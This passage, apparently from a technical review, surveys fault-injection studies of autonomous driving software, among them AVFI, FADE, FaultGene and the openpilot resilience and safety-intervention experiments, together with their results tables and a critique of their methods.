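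| Gap when the fault starts | Duration | Gap when live images return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 2 s | 50 m | Same as the golden run |
| 60 m | 2 s | 30 m | Hard braking, no collision |
| 50 m | 2 s | 20 m | Collision at about 9 m/s |
| 60 m | 3 s | 15 m | Collision at about 12 m/s |

A claim that a system "tolerates a frozen camera" therefore means little without all four fields.

When a fault comes and goes, its effect depends on its timing as well as its total duration. For a camera that takes 10 images a second, 10% of a minute's images is 60. Losing 60 scattered images often does no harm, but if they are consecutive, the car drives for six seconds without a new image.

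In *Simulating the Effects of Sensor Failures on Autonomous Vehicles for Safety Evaluation* (2025), Matos, Durães and Cunha store such a specification in a file that their software reads for each run. A position on the map triggers the fault, and a duration of zero makes it permanent. Triggers can also be chosen by analyzing which situations are hazardous, as in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018).

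### Injection points from lens to brakes

An early tool, AVFI, can inject faults at most points between the sensors and the brakes. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) used it in CARLA on a neural network agent that learned to drive by imitation and uses one forward-facing camera. They first presented the paper, *AVFI*, at a workshop in 2018.

AVFI injects faults into raw sensor data by altering each image on its way from the CARLA simulator to the network. This works for any fault that changes the image, including dirt, noise and dead pixels, and requires no changes to the driving software. But it can't show how the sensor would react to the fault or its cause. For example, a real camera shortens its exposure when facing a bright light, and a real lidar may report that its window is dirty.

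**Module outputs.** A tester can bypass the sensors and delete a van from the detector's list of objects. This takes little compute and shows how the planner responds to a missed van, whatever the cause, but not whether the detector would ever miss that van. An end-to-end model may not have an object list.

**Network weights and activations.** Weights are the numbers a network learns in training, and activations are the temporary values it computes for each input. A changed weight affects every frame until the software reloads the network, while a changed activation may affect only one. AVFI adds noise to the weights to imitate hardware failures. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) searches for which bits to flip in openpilot's network, and when, to cause the most damage. Injecting faults at this level also saves computing time.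 TIARA, a method from Hegde and colleagues, starts with faults in the network to get an early estimate of how faulty hardware would affect the whole vehicle. However, changing a network's numbers can't represent a hardware fault that crashes the program running the network.

**Processor state.** Flipping a bit in a register, one of the small stores a processor uses for calculations, can reproduce such a crash, but it might also produce a wrong number elsewhere in the software or have no effect. Flipping bits this way is closer to a real hardware fault, but the tester has to run the complete software each time, and few flips are dangerous. The tester also needs to know which parts of the hardware correct their own errors, because a flip there would do no harm in a real car.

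AVFI can delay the network's output by a set number of frames, so that every value is correct but late. A delay of 30 frames, or two seconds at the simulator's 15 frames a second, led to many more traffic violations. Such delays are hard to study in an ordinary simulation because it can pause the traffic while the driving software catches up.

**Actuator commands.** AVFI can also corrupt a steering or braking command after the network has produced it. This tests how the car responds to a bad command but doesn't test perception. The test can exaggerate the danger if the simulation leaves out hardware that would block the command, such as openpilot's panda.

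### Measuring the effect

AVFI reports four measures of safety:

- mission success rate, the share of trips the agent completes within a time limit;
- traffic violations per kilometre, which include leaving the lane, driving on the curb and collisions;
- accidents per kilometre, which count only collisions;
- time to traffic violation, measured from the injection of the fault.

No single measure is enough. A fault that makes the car stop permanently causes no further violations, but it lowers the mission success rate. Time to violation shows how long a safety monitor has to detect the fault and respond. If that time is typically one second, a monitor that takes two will usually be too late.

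Jha and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Apart from the effect of delays, they found that faulty sensor data made both mission success and violations vary more between test scenarios.

*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (2022) is a later experience report on another trained driving agent in CARLA. It combines software faults with adversarial attacks, which are changes designed to mislead a network. Both could cause wrong decisions that severely endangered safety. The report contributes a method that others can easily repeat with open-source tools.

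CarFASE (Maleki, Farooqui and Sangchoolie, 2023) provides a library of faults and attacks and runs series of tests automatically. Its developers demonstrated it on openpilot. According to Matos and colleagues, brightening the camera image made the car worse at keeping its lane.

Matos and colleagues tested Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, in a CARLA city. They silenced a sensor or added severe noise to it. Each fault started at one of five places on the map and lasted until the end of the run. Faults in the lidar and the gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is turning, often led to erratic driving and collisions. Autoware tolerated faults in satellite positioning and the accelerometers well. They did not test camera faults because the camera did not work in their version of Autoware.

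### A catalogue of sensor faults

These projects each chose their own list of faults, which makes their results hard to compare. Possenti and colleagues offer a common list for cameras, lidar and radar, along with an open-source toolkit of 94 routines that apply the faults to recorded data. They sort faults by cause:

| Category | Example | Camera routines | Lidar routines | Radar routines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
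| Hardware | Cracked lens | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Environmental | Fog, or mud on the sensor's window | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Calibration | Sensor no longer points the right way | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Software | Lost or late data | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Synergistic | Cracked lens that lets in moisture | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 41 | 27 | 26 |

"Software" here means the sensor's own software, so a detector's mistakes don't count as software faults. The group derived the synergistic faults by combining faults from the other categories, and the list doesn't show how often these combinations occur on the road.

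Sorting faults by cause helps predict which safeguards will work. If the sun blinds the camera, the radar still measures distance. If a knock turns the lidar slightly, its scans still look clean but show every object in the wrong place. Giving more weight to the sensor with the clearest data won't correct this error.

Most faults come in four severities: mild, moderate, severe and extreme. A few, such as a sensor that stops sending data, are either on or off. Some severity settings use physical formulas. For fog, the toolkit multiplies the strength of each lidar return by exp(−2σr), where r is the distance to the object and σ rises with the density of the fog. The factor of 2 accounts for the laser light passing through the fog twice. Visibility is 3.912/σ, so if visibility is 100 metres, σ is about 0.039 and a van 40 metres away returns about 4% of its normal signal. Possenti and colleagues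 use the formula to set the severity and do not present it as a model of how far a lidar can detect objects.

The toolkit applies faults in bursts, or unbroken runs of faulty frames. A crack stays in the same place throughout a burst, while naturally brief faults get a new random pattern in each frame. A worn laser can get gradually worse, from mild to extreme. Late data is delayed by one, two, four or eight frames, depending on severity. Eight frames last 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar, and two seconds for the radar, which records only four frames a second. Each frame has a label with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor, so developers can measure how quickly a monitor detects the fault.

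The published examples show qualitatively what selected faults do to one camera image, one lidar scan and one radar scan from Boreas, a dataset of drives in varied weather. For some pictures, the group tried 100 random patterns and chose the one with the most visible effect. The group did not run a detector or a driving agent on the altered data. The toolkit works on recordings, so testing an agent with it would also be open-loop unless someone connected it to a simulator.

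### Searching over camera and lidar faults

A crack in a camera lens can be long or short, and it can cross the middle of the image or only a corner. Testing a few arbitrary cracks could easily miss the dangerous ones. Tian and colleagues' tool, FADE, searches for them. It covers 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault, ranging from damage, such as a broken lens, to outside interference, such as laser light from other cars' lidars.

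FADE first runs Apollo in a scenario without a fault and continues only if Apollo drives safely. It then tries four random versions of the fault and scores each one by how much closer it brings the car to a collision and how far it moves the car from its fault-free path. A genetic algorithm combines the best versions and randomly changes their settings. The search ends when the top four stay the same for three generations.

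A safety violation can be a collision, but also speeding, running a red light, blocking another road user or failing to reach the destination. A scenario counts against a fault only if more than five versions of the fault cause a violation in it. The group used 100 simulated scenarios for each fault and repeated the experiment ten times. The averages below appear to be numbers of scenarios out of 100:

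| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Worst of the other faults | 34.2 (broken lens) | 87.4 (electromagnetic interference) |
| Mildest of the other faults | 0.2 (mist) | 51.0 (noise from faulty circuits) |

Apollo coped fairly well with half of the camera faults but with none of the lidar faults. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo gets its distances from the lidar, so when the lidar tilts, obstacles appear in the wrong place. The camera mainly helps to identify objects, and the lidar can make up for a slight camera misalignment. These roles are specific to Apollo, and a tilted camera could be far more dangerous in a car without lidar.

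Some camera faults caused trouble in only a few situations. A reddish tint made Apollo mistake green traffic lights for red ones and stop. A yellowish tint made it mistake yellow lights for green ones and drive on.

These are worst-case results, because FADE searches for harmful versions of each fault. A score of 95 means that FADE could find several dangerous tilts in 95 scenarios, not that 95% of tilted lidars cause violations. The scores also depend on the range of settings FADE may search, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge. Rain on both the camera and the lidar caused violations in 38.7 scenarios, while rain and snow on the lidar alone caused them in 85.8. Degrading the camera as well should rarely make a car safer, so the two tests probably used different settings.

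The group also replaced the genetic search with random settings and ran the same number of tests. Random settings still exposed problems with every type of lidar fault, but they produced fewer violations overall and missed some of the critical camera faults.

### Tests written by a language model

Some faults depend on the computer in the car. A hardware-in-the-loop rig runs the driving software on the same kind of computer, connected to a simulator that supplies sensor data and carries out the software's commands. The rig exposes real processing delays, but engineers usually write each faulty scenario by hand.

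*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model, Qwen3-14B, to write driving scenarios that contain faults. The model receives a normal scenario as a short program, and the type, timing and severity of a fault. It returns a new program that should keep the same road and traffic and add the fault's effects. The test rig can delay or drop camera images, misalign sensors and flip bits in processor registers.

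To train the model, the researchers ran its early programs on the rig. A second model compared videos of these runs with videos of tests that engineers had written, and the researchers used the differences to correct the programs. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on 600 corrected examples and tested it on 200 new combinations of scenario and fault. For a modular driving system, the share of programs that compiled and ran to the end rose from about 55% to 89%.

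The generated tests also led to similar conclusions about which manoeuvres are fragile. The table shows mission success rates for the modular system when the camera drops a share of its frames:

| Manoeuvre | 1% dropped, engineers' tests | 1% dropped, generated tests | 10% dropped, engineers' tests | 10% dropped, generated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
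| Sharp turn | 100.0% | 99.6% | 88.8% | 86.2% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 94.8% | 54.6% | 62.3% |

In both sets of tests, missing frames harmed overtaking the most, and flipped bits did the most harm in the control software and the least in perception. A wrong steering command acts on the car directly, while later frames or modules may correct a wrong detection.

Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that preparing tests for one type of fault takes ten minutes instead of twelve hours. In a campaign of 1,000 runs and 20 fault types, that would cut the total time from 440 hours to about 203, since the runs would take just as long. The estimate excludes preparing the training examples, which relied on handwritten tests.

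The fault in each training example also had to reduce safety. If it had too little effect, the correction step could make it more severe or change its timing. This helps find weaknesses, but it favors harmful faults, so the generated tests can't show how often a fault of a given severity would be harmless.

### Checking synthetic faults against real ones

Synthetic faults are more useful the more closely they resemble real ones, and one way to make them realistic is to base them on the sensor's known accuracy. Matos and colleagues treat lidar errors of up to 2% of the distance as normal and errors of 2% to 10% as severe. For satellite positioning, they set the severe noise at 0.0002 degrees, which they describe as around 10 metres. But 0.0002 degrees of latitude is about 22 metres, so the fault that Autoware tolerated may have been larger than they intended.

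The pattern of the noise matters as much as its size. Matos and colleagues used Gaussian noise centred on the true value, and they note that real errors often behave differently. If position readings have independent random errors of typically 10 metres, averaging 100 of them reduces the error to about 1 metre. But if signals bouncing off a building shift every reading 10 metres to the left, the average is still 10 metres off. Autoware's tolerance of noisy positioning therefore may not extend to streets with tall buildings. Gaussian noise also doesn't reproduce the missing and stray lidar points that rain causes.

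Different models of the same fault can also give very different results. When Tian and colleagues ran their search with misalignment faults from an existing benchmark, Apollo committed violations in 52.5 scenarios, compared with 95.9 for FADE's own version. They take this as evidence that FADE is more effective, but the comparison doesn't show which version is closer to a sensor that has come loose on a bumpy road.

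Their tests on a real car running Apollo are better evidence. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, tilted or moved the lidar, and shone a powerful flashlight at both sensors. For each fault, they picked ten violations from the simulations and tried to reproduce them, then repeated this four more times with a new selection:

| Fault | Simulated violations reproduced on the real car |
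|---|---|
| Paper on the lens | 60% |
| Confetti on the lens | 62% |
| Lidar moved | 80% |
| Lidar tilted | 82% |
| Strong light on both sensors | 92% |

Most of the simulated violations therefore also happened on a real car, which few other fault-injection studies can show. But the group used cardboard boxes in place of other road users, and chose faults that had caused many violations in simulation and would not damage the sensors. They report no matching runs of the real car without the fault, so some of the failures may have had other causes. They also did not check whether faults that were harmless in simulation were harmless on the real car. Since paper and confetti are substitutes for real dirt, the experiment tests the simulator more than the fault models.

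A direct check would compare synthetic faults with data from sensors that are actually dirty, worn or damaged. Possenti and colleagues have not yet done this for their toolkit, and they advise against treating its results as quantitative safety figures. For weather, they could start with Boreas, which includes drives in rain and snow. For a worn laser or a cracked lens, someone would first have to record data with the damaged sensor.

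## The openpilot experiments

openpilot suits fault injection well because its code is public and thousands of people drive with it. In 2018 Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh of the University of Virginia published *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent*, which compares two ways of choosing the moment for a fault. A second study, from 2025, tested which safeguards prevent a crash once perception has gone wrong. Alemzadeh took part in both.

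The 2018 group tested openpilot 0.4.2, which controlled speed and steering mostly separately. Its adaptive cruise control used the car's own radar to measure the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Its lane keeping used a camera and a neural network to find the lane markings, and steered toward the middle of the lane.

### Working backward from accidents

This version had 146 Python files with over 22,000 lines of code. Injecting faults at random places and times could take a long time to cause anything dangerous. Rubaiyat and colleagues narrowed down where and when to inject them with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed.

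Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, mostly trace accidents to failures of individual components. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it also covers missed detections that occur when no component has malfunctioned.

The analysis starts with the accidents to avoid and works back to the hazards that could lead to them. The group chose three hazards:

- The car follows the vehicle ahead too closely, which can lead to a rear-end collision.
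- The car slows to a full stop with no vehicle ahead, which can cause congestion or a collision from behind.
- The car leaves its lane, which can lead to a collision with something at the side.

The next step is to map the loop from sensors to software to gas, brake and steering, and work out how each command could create a hazard. Under STPA, a command can be hazardous because it is missing when the car needs it, given when the car doesn't need it, badly timed, or applied for too long or too short a time. In one of the group's simulations, faulty radar data caused the car to stop braking too soon, then accelerate at the wrong moment and hit the vehicle ahead.

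### When a command is dangerous

Whether accelerating is dangerous depends on the situation, which STPA calls the context. Rubaiyat and colleagues described it with two quantities. Headway time is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the ego vehicle's speed, and they took 2 to 3 seconds as the safe minimum. Relative speed is the ego vehicle's speed minus that of the vehicle ahead, so it is positive when the gap is closing. Their context table for speed commands comes down to this:

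| Headway time | Gap closing? | Hazardous commands | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the safe minimum | No | None | None |
| Below the safe minimum | Yes | Accelerating, or not braking | Following too closely |
| Above the safe minimum | No | Braking, or not accelerating | Unnecessary stop |
| Above the safe minimum | Yes | Accelerating, or not braking | Following too closely |

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 mph (26.8 metres per second), 50 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 40 mph. The headway time is 50 / 26.8, or about 1.9 seconds, which is below the minimum. The gap is closing at 20 mph, so accelerating is hazardous, and so is failing to brake. If neither vehicle changes speed, they will collide in 5.6 seconds.

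The injection software corrupts the radar reading only when the headway is short and the gap is closing. If the reading changes from 50 metres to 90, the apparent headway rises to 3.4 seconds and openpilot has much less reason to brake. The same error would probably have no effect on an empty road or behind a vehicle that is pulling away.

The table is crude. With only two levels of headway, it marks accelerating as hazardous whenever the gap is closing, even if the slower vehicle is 300 metres away. It also marks accelerating as safe for a car that is tailgating at the same speed as the vehicle ahead, although the gap would start to close a moment later. These errors matter less for a trigger, which only has to pick promising moments, than they would for a safety rule in a real car.

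### Guided and random injections

In every simulated drive, the ego vehicle started at 60 mph behind another vehicle. The group used five scenarios, in which the vehicle ahead:

1. kept a steady 40 mph;
2. kept a steady 25 mph;
3. sped up and then slowed down;
4. slowed down and then sped up;
5. slowed to a full stop.

The researchers injected 1,128 faults into each of five scenarios, one per run, for a total of 5,640. Some faults altered the radar data by adding noise, hiding the vehicle ahead, adding one that did not exist or cutting the data off. Others gave openpilot a wrong speed or steering angle from the car's own sensors. The researchers also altered the camera images with rain, fog, snow, dirt, blur and changes in brightness or contrast. In other runs, they left the images alone and directly changed the lane positions and distances that the vision software passed on.

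The group then ran another 5,640 injections with the same faults in the same variables, but started each one at a random time. Because these runs also benefited from the group's choice of where to inject, the comparison tests the triggers but does not measure how much STPA helps in choosing locations.

| | Guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | 5,640 | 5,640 |
| Faults activated | 3,678 (65.2%) | 5,640 (100%) |
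| Faults that changed openpilot's commands | 3,656 | 5,275 |
| Faults that led to a hazard | 1,316 | 1,634 |
| Hazard coverage | 35.8% | 29.0% |
| Hazards without an alert | 402 (30.5%) | 877 (53.7%) |

The guided method achieved higher hazard coverage, which is the share of activated faults that led to a hazard. Rubaiyat and colleagues present this as the main result, but say it needs more experiments.

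### Did the guided method find more?

Guided injection found fewer hazards than random injection in absolute terms. More than a third of the guided faults were never activated because the required context didn't arise, and hazard coverage excludes those runs. Counting every run, 23.3% of guided injections and 29.0% of random ones produced a hazard. Runs averaged about four and a half minutes, so a developer with a fixed amount of computer time would have found 24% more hazards by injecting at random.

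Much of the higher coverage also comes from which faults were activated. Only 25% of the guided faults that added a false vehicle to the radar data were activated, compared with 90% of those that corrupted the lane positions. False vehicles rarely caused hazards and wrong lane positions nearly always did, so activating fewer of the false-vehicle faults raised the coverage. If the guided runs had activated every fault, and each type had kept the same hazard rate, their coverage would have been about 31.4%. By this estimate, roughly two thirds of the advantage over random injection comes from the mix of activated faults.

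The remaining difference of 2.4 percentage points hides large effects in both directions:

| Fault | Hazard coverage, guided | Hazard coverage, random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lane positions | 99.8% | 78.3% |
| Rain in the image | 92.9% | 67.5% |
| Dirt on the camera | 51.4% | 37.0% |
| Snow in the image | 40.7% | 28.0% |
| Noisy radar readings | 35.6% | 54.2% |
| Wrong steering angle | 31.1% | 38.5% |
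| Vehicle ahead missing from radar | 8.3% | 32.5% |
| Fog, brightness or blur | 0% | 0.5% |

Guided triggers did better for camera faults and worse for most radar faults, probably because the two methods differed in how long faults lasted as well as when they started. A guided fault ended as soon as its context no longer applied, while a random one lasted until the end of the run. Openpilot can often recover if the vehicle ahead disappears from the radar for a couple of seconds and then reappears, but it has nothing to brake for if the vehicle never reappears.

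Starting early enough may matter more for camera faults. Each run simulated about 30 seconds of driving, and a fault that began near the end had little time to push the car out of its lane. The group suggests a similar reason for random injection's lower coverage.

A fairer experiment would give both kinds of fault the same duration and mix of types. The argument for context-based triggers is sound, and they may well be a good idea, but this experiment changed too many things at once to show it.

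### What the lane faults tested

Most of the contrast between wrong lane positions and fog concerns software that openpilot never used, so it is limited evidence of openpilot's weak points.

comma.ai had not published its vision network at the time, and openpilot's simulator had no camera. It simply assumed an endless straight lane with the car in the middle. The group therefore wrote a substitute. A small network with a single hidden layer of 10 nodes sorted patches of the image into those with a lane marking and those without. An edge detector then picked out the lines, and a clustering algorithm separated left from right. The images came from a set of recorded street scenes, which the software shifted sideways as the simulated car drifted.

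Fog and blur soften a picture, but the substitute could still find the lane edges. Rain adds thousands of thin diagonal streaks, which an edge-searching program could easily confuse with lane markings. The snow results support this explanation, since the group made the snow images by adding small white blocks to foggy ones, and coverage rose from zero to 40.7%. A large network trained on millions of real frames might instead ignore the streaks and struggle with thick fog.

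The 99.8% figure for wrong lane positions does involve openpilot's own code, because these faults bypassed the substitute. The steering software followed a badly wrong path instead of rejecting it, which is a predictable weakness in software with no other source of information about the lane. In some runs the car left its lane and then hit the vehicle ahead while trying to return.

Changing the camera's estimate of the distance ahead caused no hazards in 557 guided and 980 random injections, because openpilot's cruise control relied mainly on radar. For the same reason, a correct camera estimate could not prevent a collision when the radar was wrong, so having a second measurement of the distance gave the car almost no protection.

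### Alerts that came late or never

openpilot can warn the driver, and four kinds of alert appeared in the experiments. One meant that the steering had reached its limit, another that a collision with the vehicle ahead was likely, and the other two that the radar or camera data had stopped.

In the guided runs, 30.5% of hazards occurred without any alert. The share was 53.7% in the random runs, and it reached 75% (323 of 431 hazards) when the vehicle ahead slowed to a stop. There were also many alerts without a hazard, 656 out of 1,570 in the guided runs. Some of these alerts may still have been useful, since the faults were real.

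When an alert did come before a hazard, it came 2.7 to 6.1 seconds earlier on average, depending on the scenario. Rubaiyat and colleagues compare this with an average reaction time of 1.8 seconds and conclude that drivers would generally have enough time. That seems optimistic, because an average of 2.7 seconds includes shorter warnings, and the driver still has to brake or steer after reacting. At 60 mph, the car travels 24 metres in the remaining 0.9 seconds. However, a hazard such as a short gap is not yet a crash, so the driver may have a little longer.

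If the radar or camera data stopped completely, openpilot displayed an alert and switched itself off without first slowing the car, relying on the driver to take over. This behaviour fits comma.ai's *Safety* page, which describes openpilot as "failsafe passive".

A later study, *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), looked for dangerous situations in which openpilot combined its sensor data wrongly. It also found a gap in the collision warning, which was on throughout but did not trigger for any of the errors, even though openpilot's own network had detected the vehicle ahead.

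### Four safeguards against wrong perception

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) added a separate emergency brake and a driver who could respond to the alerts, both of which the 2018 experiments lacked. They ran openpilot 0.9.7, an end-to-end version, in the MetaDrive simulator.

Adversarial patches are printed patterns that cause a network to misread an image. The group changed the network's outputs directly, by amounts that earlier work had reported, instead of putting patches into the simulated scenes, because many patches have no effect and it wanted to test the safeguards. It changed the estimated distance to the vehicle ahead in one set of runs, the curve that the car should follow in another, and both in a third. An ordinary perception mistake of the same size and duration would have the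 same effect on the car.

They tested four safeguards:

- **A driver** who brakes hard or steers back to the middle of the lane 2.5 seconds after a warning sign, such as a collision alert, unexpected acceleration or a lane line less than half a metre away.
- **Automatic emergency braking (AEB)**, in two versions. One used the same corrupted distance as openpilot, and the other had an independent sensor.
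- **Limits on commands**, which block acceleration above 2 metres per second squared and braking above 3.5. In a real car the panda enforces such limits, but the simulator had no panda, so the group copied its logic.
- **Learned recovery**, a small network trained on normal driving. It took over when its own commands had differed from openpilot's by too much for too long. The group gave it correct sensor data even when openpilot's was wrong.

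The ego vehicle approached slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios, including a vehicle cutting in and a vehicle braking suddenly to a stop. With two starting distances, three types of error and ten repetitions, that made 360 runs of 100 seconds for each combination of safeguards. Without any safeguard, every run with an error ended in an accident, which the group defined as a collision or leaving the lane. The table shows the share of accidents prevented:

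| Safeguards | Distance error | Curve error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| AEB with corrupted data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| AEB with independent sensor | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits, AEB with corrupted data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits, AEB with independent sensor | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
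| Learned recovery | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

Each percentage comes from about 120 runs, so chance alone could move it by around nine points either way. That is enough to explain the difference between 45.8% and 48.3%. The difference between 19.2% and 100% is far too large to be chance, and it comes entirely from where the emergency brake got its data.

The 100% figure comes from a simulated AEB that brakes very early. Its first stage applies 90% of full braking when the time to collision falls below the car's speed (in metres per second) divided by 3.8. At 50 mph this threshold is 5.9 seconds, so the car brakes hard from 53 metres behind a vehicle doing 30 mph. In the error-free runs with steady traffic at that speed, the shortest time to collision averaged 5.7 seconds. An AEB with these settings might therefore intervene during ordinary driving, and Chen and colleagues do not report how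 often it would. A manufacturer would have to accept less protection to avoid constant false alarms.

The AEB also prevented about 40% of accidents from curve errors, although it cannot steer. In these runs the car was accelerating toward a vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. Without a vehicle ahead, the AEB would not have braked.

Openpilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs even without any errors, so the errors do not explain all of the accidents. Ten of those crashes happened in the 20 runs where the vehicle ahead braked suddenly to a stop. The collision warning triggered, but openpilot had approached too fast to stop in time.

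### Safeguards that get in each other's way

With both errors present, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, while the driver, limits and AEB together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the AEB, which has priority over the driver in their simulation and so can override a driver who is trying to steer back into the lane.

Their own figures suggest a different explanation, because the drop appeared when the group added limits on openpilot's commands. The driver with those limits and no AEB prevented just 38.3%, and adding either version of the AEB raised the rate. They do not explain why the limits would make a driver so much less effective, and they did not test the driver and AEB without the limits. The conflict may be real, but the experiment doesn't show that the AEB causes it.

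For distance errors, the learned recovery cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but side accidents rose from 17.5% to 65.8%. It had learned to keep its distance but had not learned to stay in its lane, even with correct sensor data. Chen and colleagues describe it as a basic model, so a better one might avoid the side accidents.

The group also varied the driver's reaction time, with no other safeguard active:

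| Type of error | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 3.0 s | 3.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 53.3% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 41.7% |
| Curve | 77.5% | 55.8% | 58.1% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 40.0% |
| Both | 70.8% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 60.8% | 53.3% |

Faster reactions help most with steering errors, because a car can leave its lane within a second or two. Even when the simulated driver reacts in one second, it fails to prevent almost half the accidents caused by distance errors. Real drivers would probably do worse, because the simulated driver notices every warning sign and responds correctly, while a real driver's attention may drift after the car has driven well for an hour without help. However, a real driver might brake earlier on seeing the gap shrink, which the simulation's fixed rules do not fully capture.

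All the main tests took place on a dry highway on a bright morning. With road grip reduced by three quarters, as on ice, the driver, limits and AEB with corrupted data together prevented 18.3% of accidents caused by curve errors, down from 47.3%.

### What has changed since

comma.ai has since replaced the driving software that both groups tested. Lane positions no longer steer the car, so an equivalent of the 2018 lane faults would have to corrupt the planned path itself, which is close to what Chen and colleagues did with the curve.

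Their version predates another large change. Until 2025, openpilot's network predicted the path a human would drive, and a hand-coded planner worked out how to reach it. According to *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai removed that planner from steering altogether, and from speed control in the optional Experimental mode. Chill mode, the standard alternative, still used a conventional rule to follow the car ahead, so a wrong estimate of the distance to that car could still cause a collision, much as in the 2025 experiment.

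The same release improved the detection of stopped cars. comma.ai found that it had ignored 78% of low-speed frames when training the network to detect the car ahead, and reduced this to 52%. It then tested the new model in 25 CARLA scenarios in which the ego vehicle approaches a stopped car. The published results give the network's confidence that a car was there, but not whether openpilot stopped in time.

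comma.ai trained the model in *openpilot 0.11* on simulated drives with deliberate delays and errors in steering, gas and brakes, which it calls essential for robustness on real roads. The model may therefore recover better from small disturbances than the ones the two groups tested. Whether it would recover from a large, lasting error in the distance to the car ahead is a separate matter, and neither experiment can answer it.

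Safeguards outside the network have changed less. comma.ai uses mutation testing to check the code that limits commands, adding small bugs on purpose to see whether the safety tests catch them. Version 0.11 cut the time for this check from 45 minutes to 30 seconds, so developers can run it far more often. It covers the limits, not perception. Anyone can publish a modified version of openpilot, known as a fork. The *Safety* page tells fork developers not to weaken the driver monitoring, a camera-based system that detects distraction, or the checks on excessive steering and braking. The penalty is a ban from comma.ai's servers, but the software can still drive a car.

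The context table remains more useful than the results because headway and relative speed describe the traffic, not the software. A simulator can therefore also use them to trigger faults in an end-to-end model.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

In both studies, openpilot did worst when the vehicle ahead came to a stop. Hazard coverage in that scenario was 45.1% for guided faults and 38.2% for random faults, the highest of the five scenarios in each case. The same scenario accounted for 10 of the 12 crashes that happened without an injected error in the 2025 study.

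Real crashes have since raised the same concern. On 21 September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into comma.ai's devices and openpilot. The investigation concerns five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the same lane and covers an estimated 30,000 devices (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA's early review suggests that openpilot may not have adequately detected or responded to those vehicles.

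The investigation has not established a cause. NHTSA confirmed that the system was "on or engaged" in several of the crashes, but a device can be on without driving the car. Some of the cars may also have been running forks. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, the car in one of the two fatal crashes was using a fork called FrogPilot when it hit a police car parked in a traffic lane with its lights flashing.

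Better detection would help only if it came early enough for the car to stop. At the braking limit that Chen and colleagues copied from the panda, 3.5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 60 mph needs about 103 metres to stop. If openpilot first detects a stationary vehicle at 80 metres, it cannot avoid the collision by braking within that limit. The driver or the car's automatic emergency braking system would have to brake harder, and some cars disable that system while openpilot is active.

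## Finding the few dangerous faults among millions

In the 2018 openpilot experiments, 29% of randomly injected faults led to a hazard, but those faults were large and lasted until the end of the run. Many faults in a car's computer are much smaller and briefer. For example, a particle from space might flip one bit from 0 to 1, or the reverse, during a single calculation, with the computer working normally again by the next camera frame. A tester who injects such faults at random can wait weeks for one that endangers the car. Some tools therefore predict which faults are dangerous before simulating them.

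### Why most hardware faults do no harm

A fault that lasts only a moment is called transient. Ageing parts and manufacturing defects cause faults that are permanent or that come and go, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, use an industry scheme with four possible outcomes:

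- **Benign:** the program's output is still correct.
- **Corrected:** the hardware notices the error and repairs it.
- **Detected but uncorrectable:** the hardware notices the error but can't repair it.
- **Silent data corruption:** the output is wrong and the hardware gives no sign of it.

Silent corruption is the main worry in a car because a backup system can take over if the software crashes or the hardware raises an error, but a wrong steering command looks like any other command.

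Jha and colleagues used DriveFI, the fault injector they present in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, to measure how often this happens. They tested two driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. On DriveAV, they flipped one or two bits in the result of a random instruction on the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs the neural networks. In 2,400 simulated highway drives, 1.9% of the faults silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None caused a hazard, which they defined as coming within 1 metre of the closest obstacle ahead or straying more than 0.8 metres from the middle of the lane.

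The group also corrupted the outputs of software modules in both systems. In total, 5,000 random experiments over several weeks produced no hazard. They give three reasons:

- The software recalculates everything 60 to 100 times a second, so a correct value soon replaces a wrong one.
- Filters and controllers smooth out sudden changes. Suppose the tracker expects a van at 40 metres and a corrupted measurement puts it at 80. A filter that gives new measurements a weight of 0.2 moves its estimate only to 48 metres, and the next correct measurement starts to pull it back.
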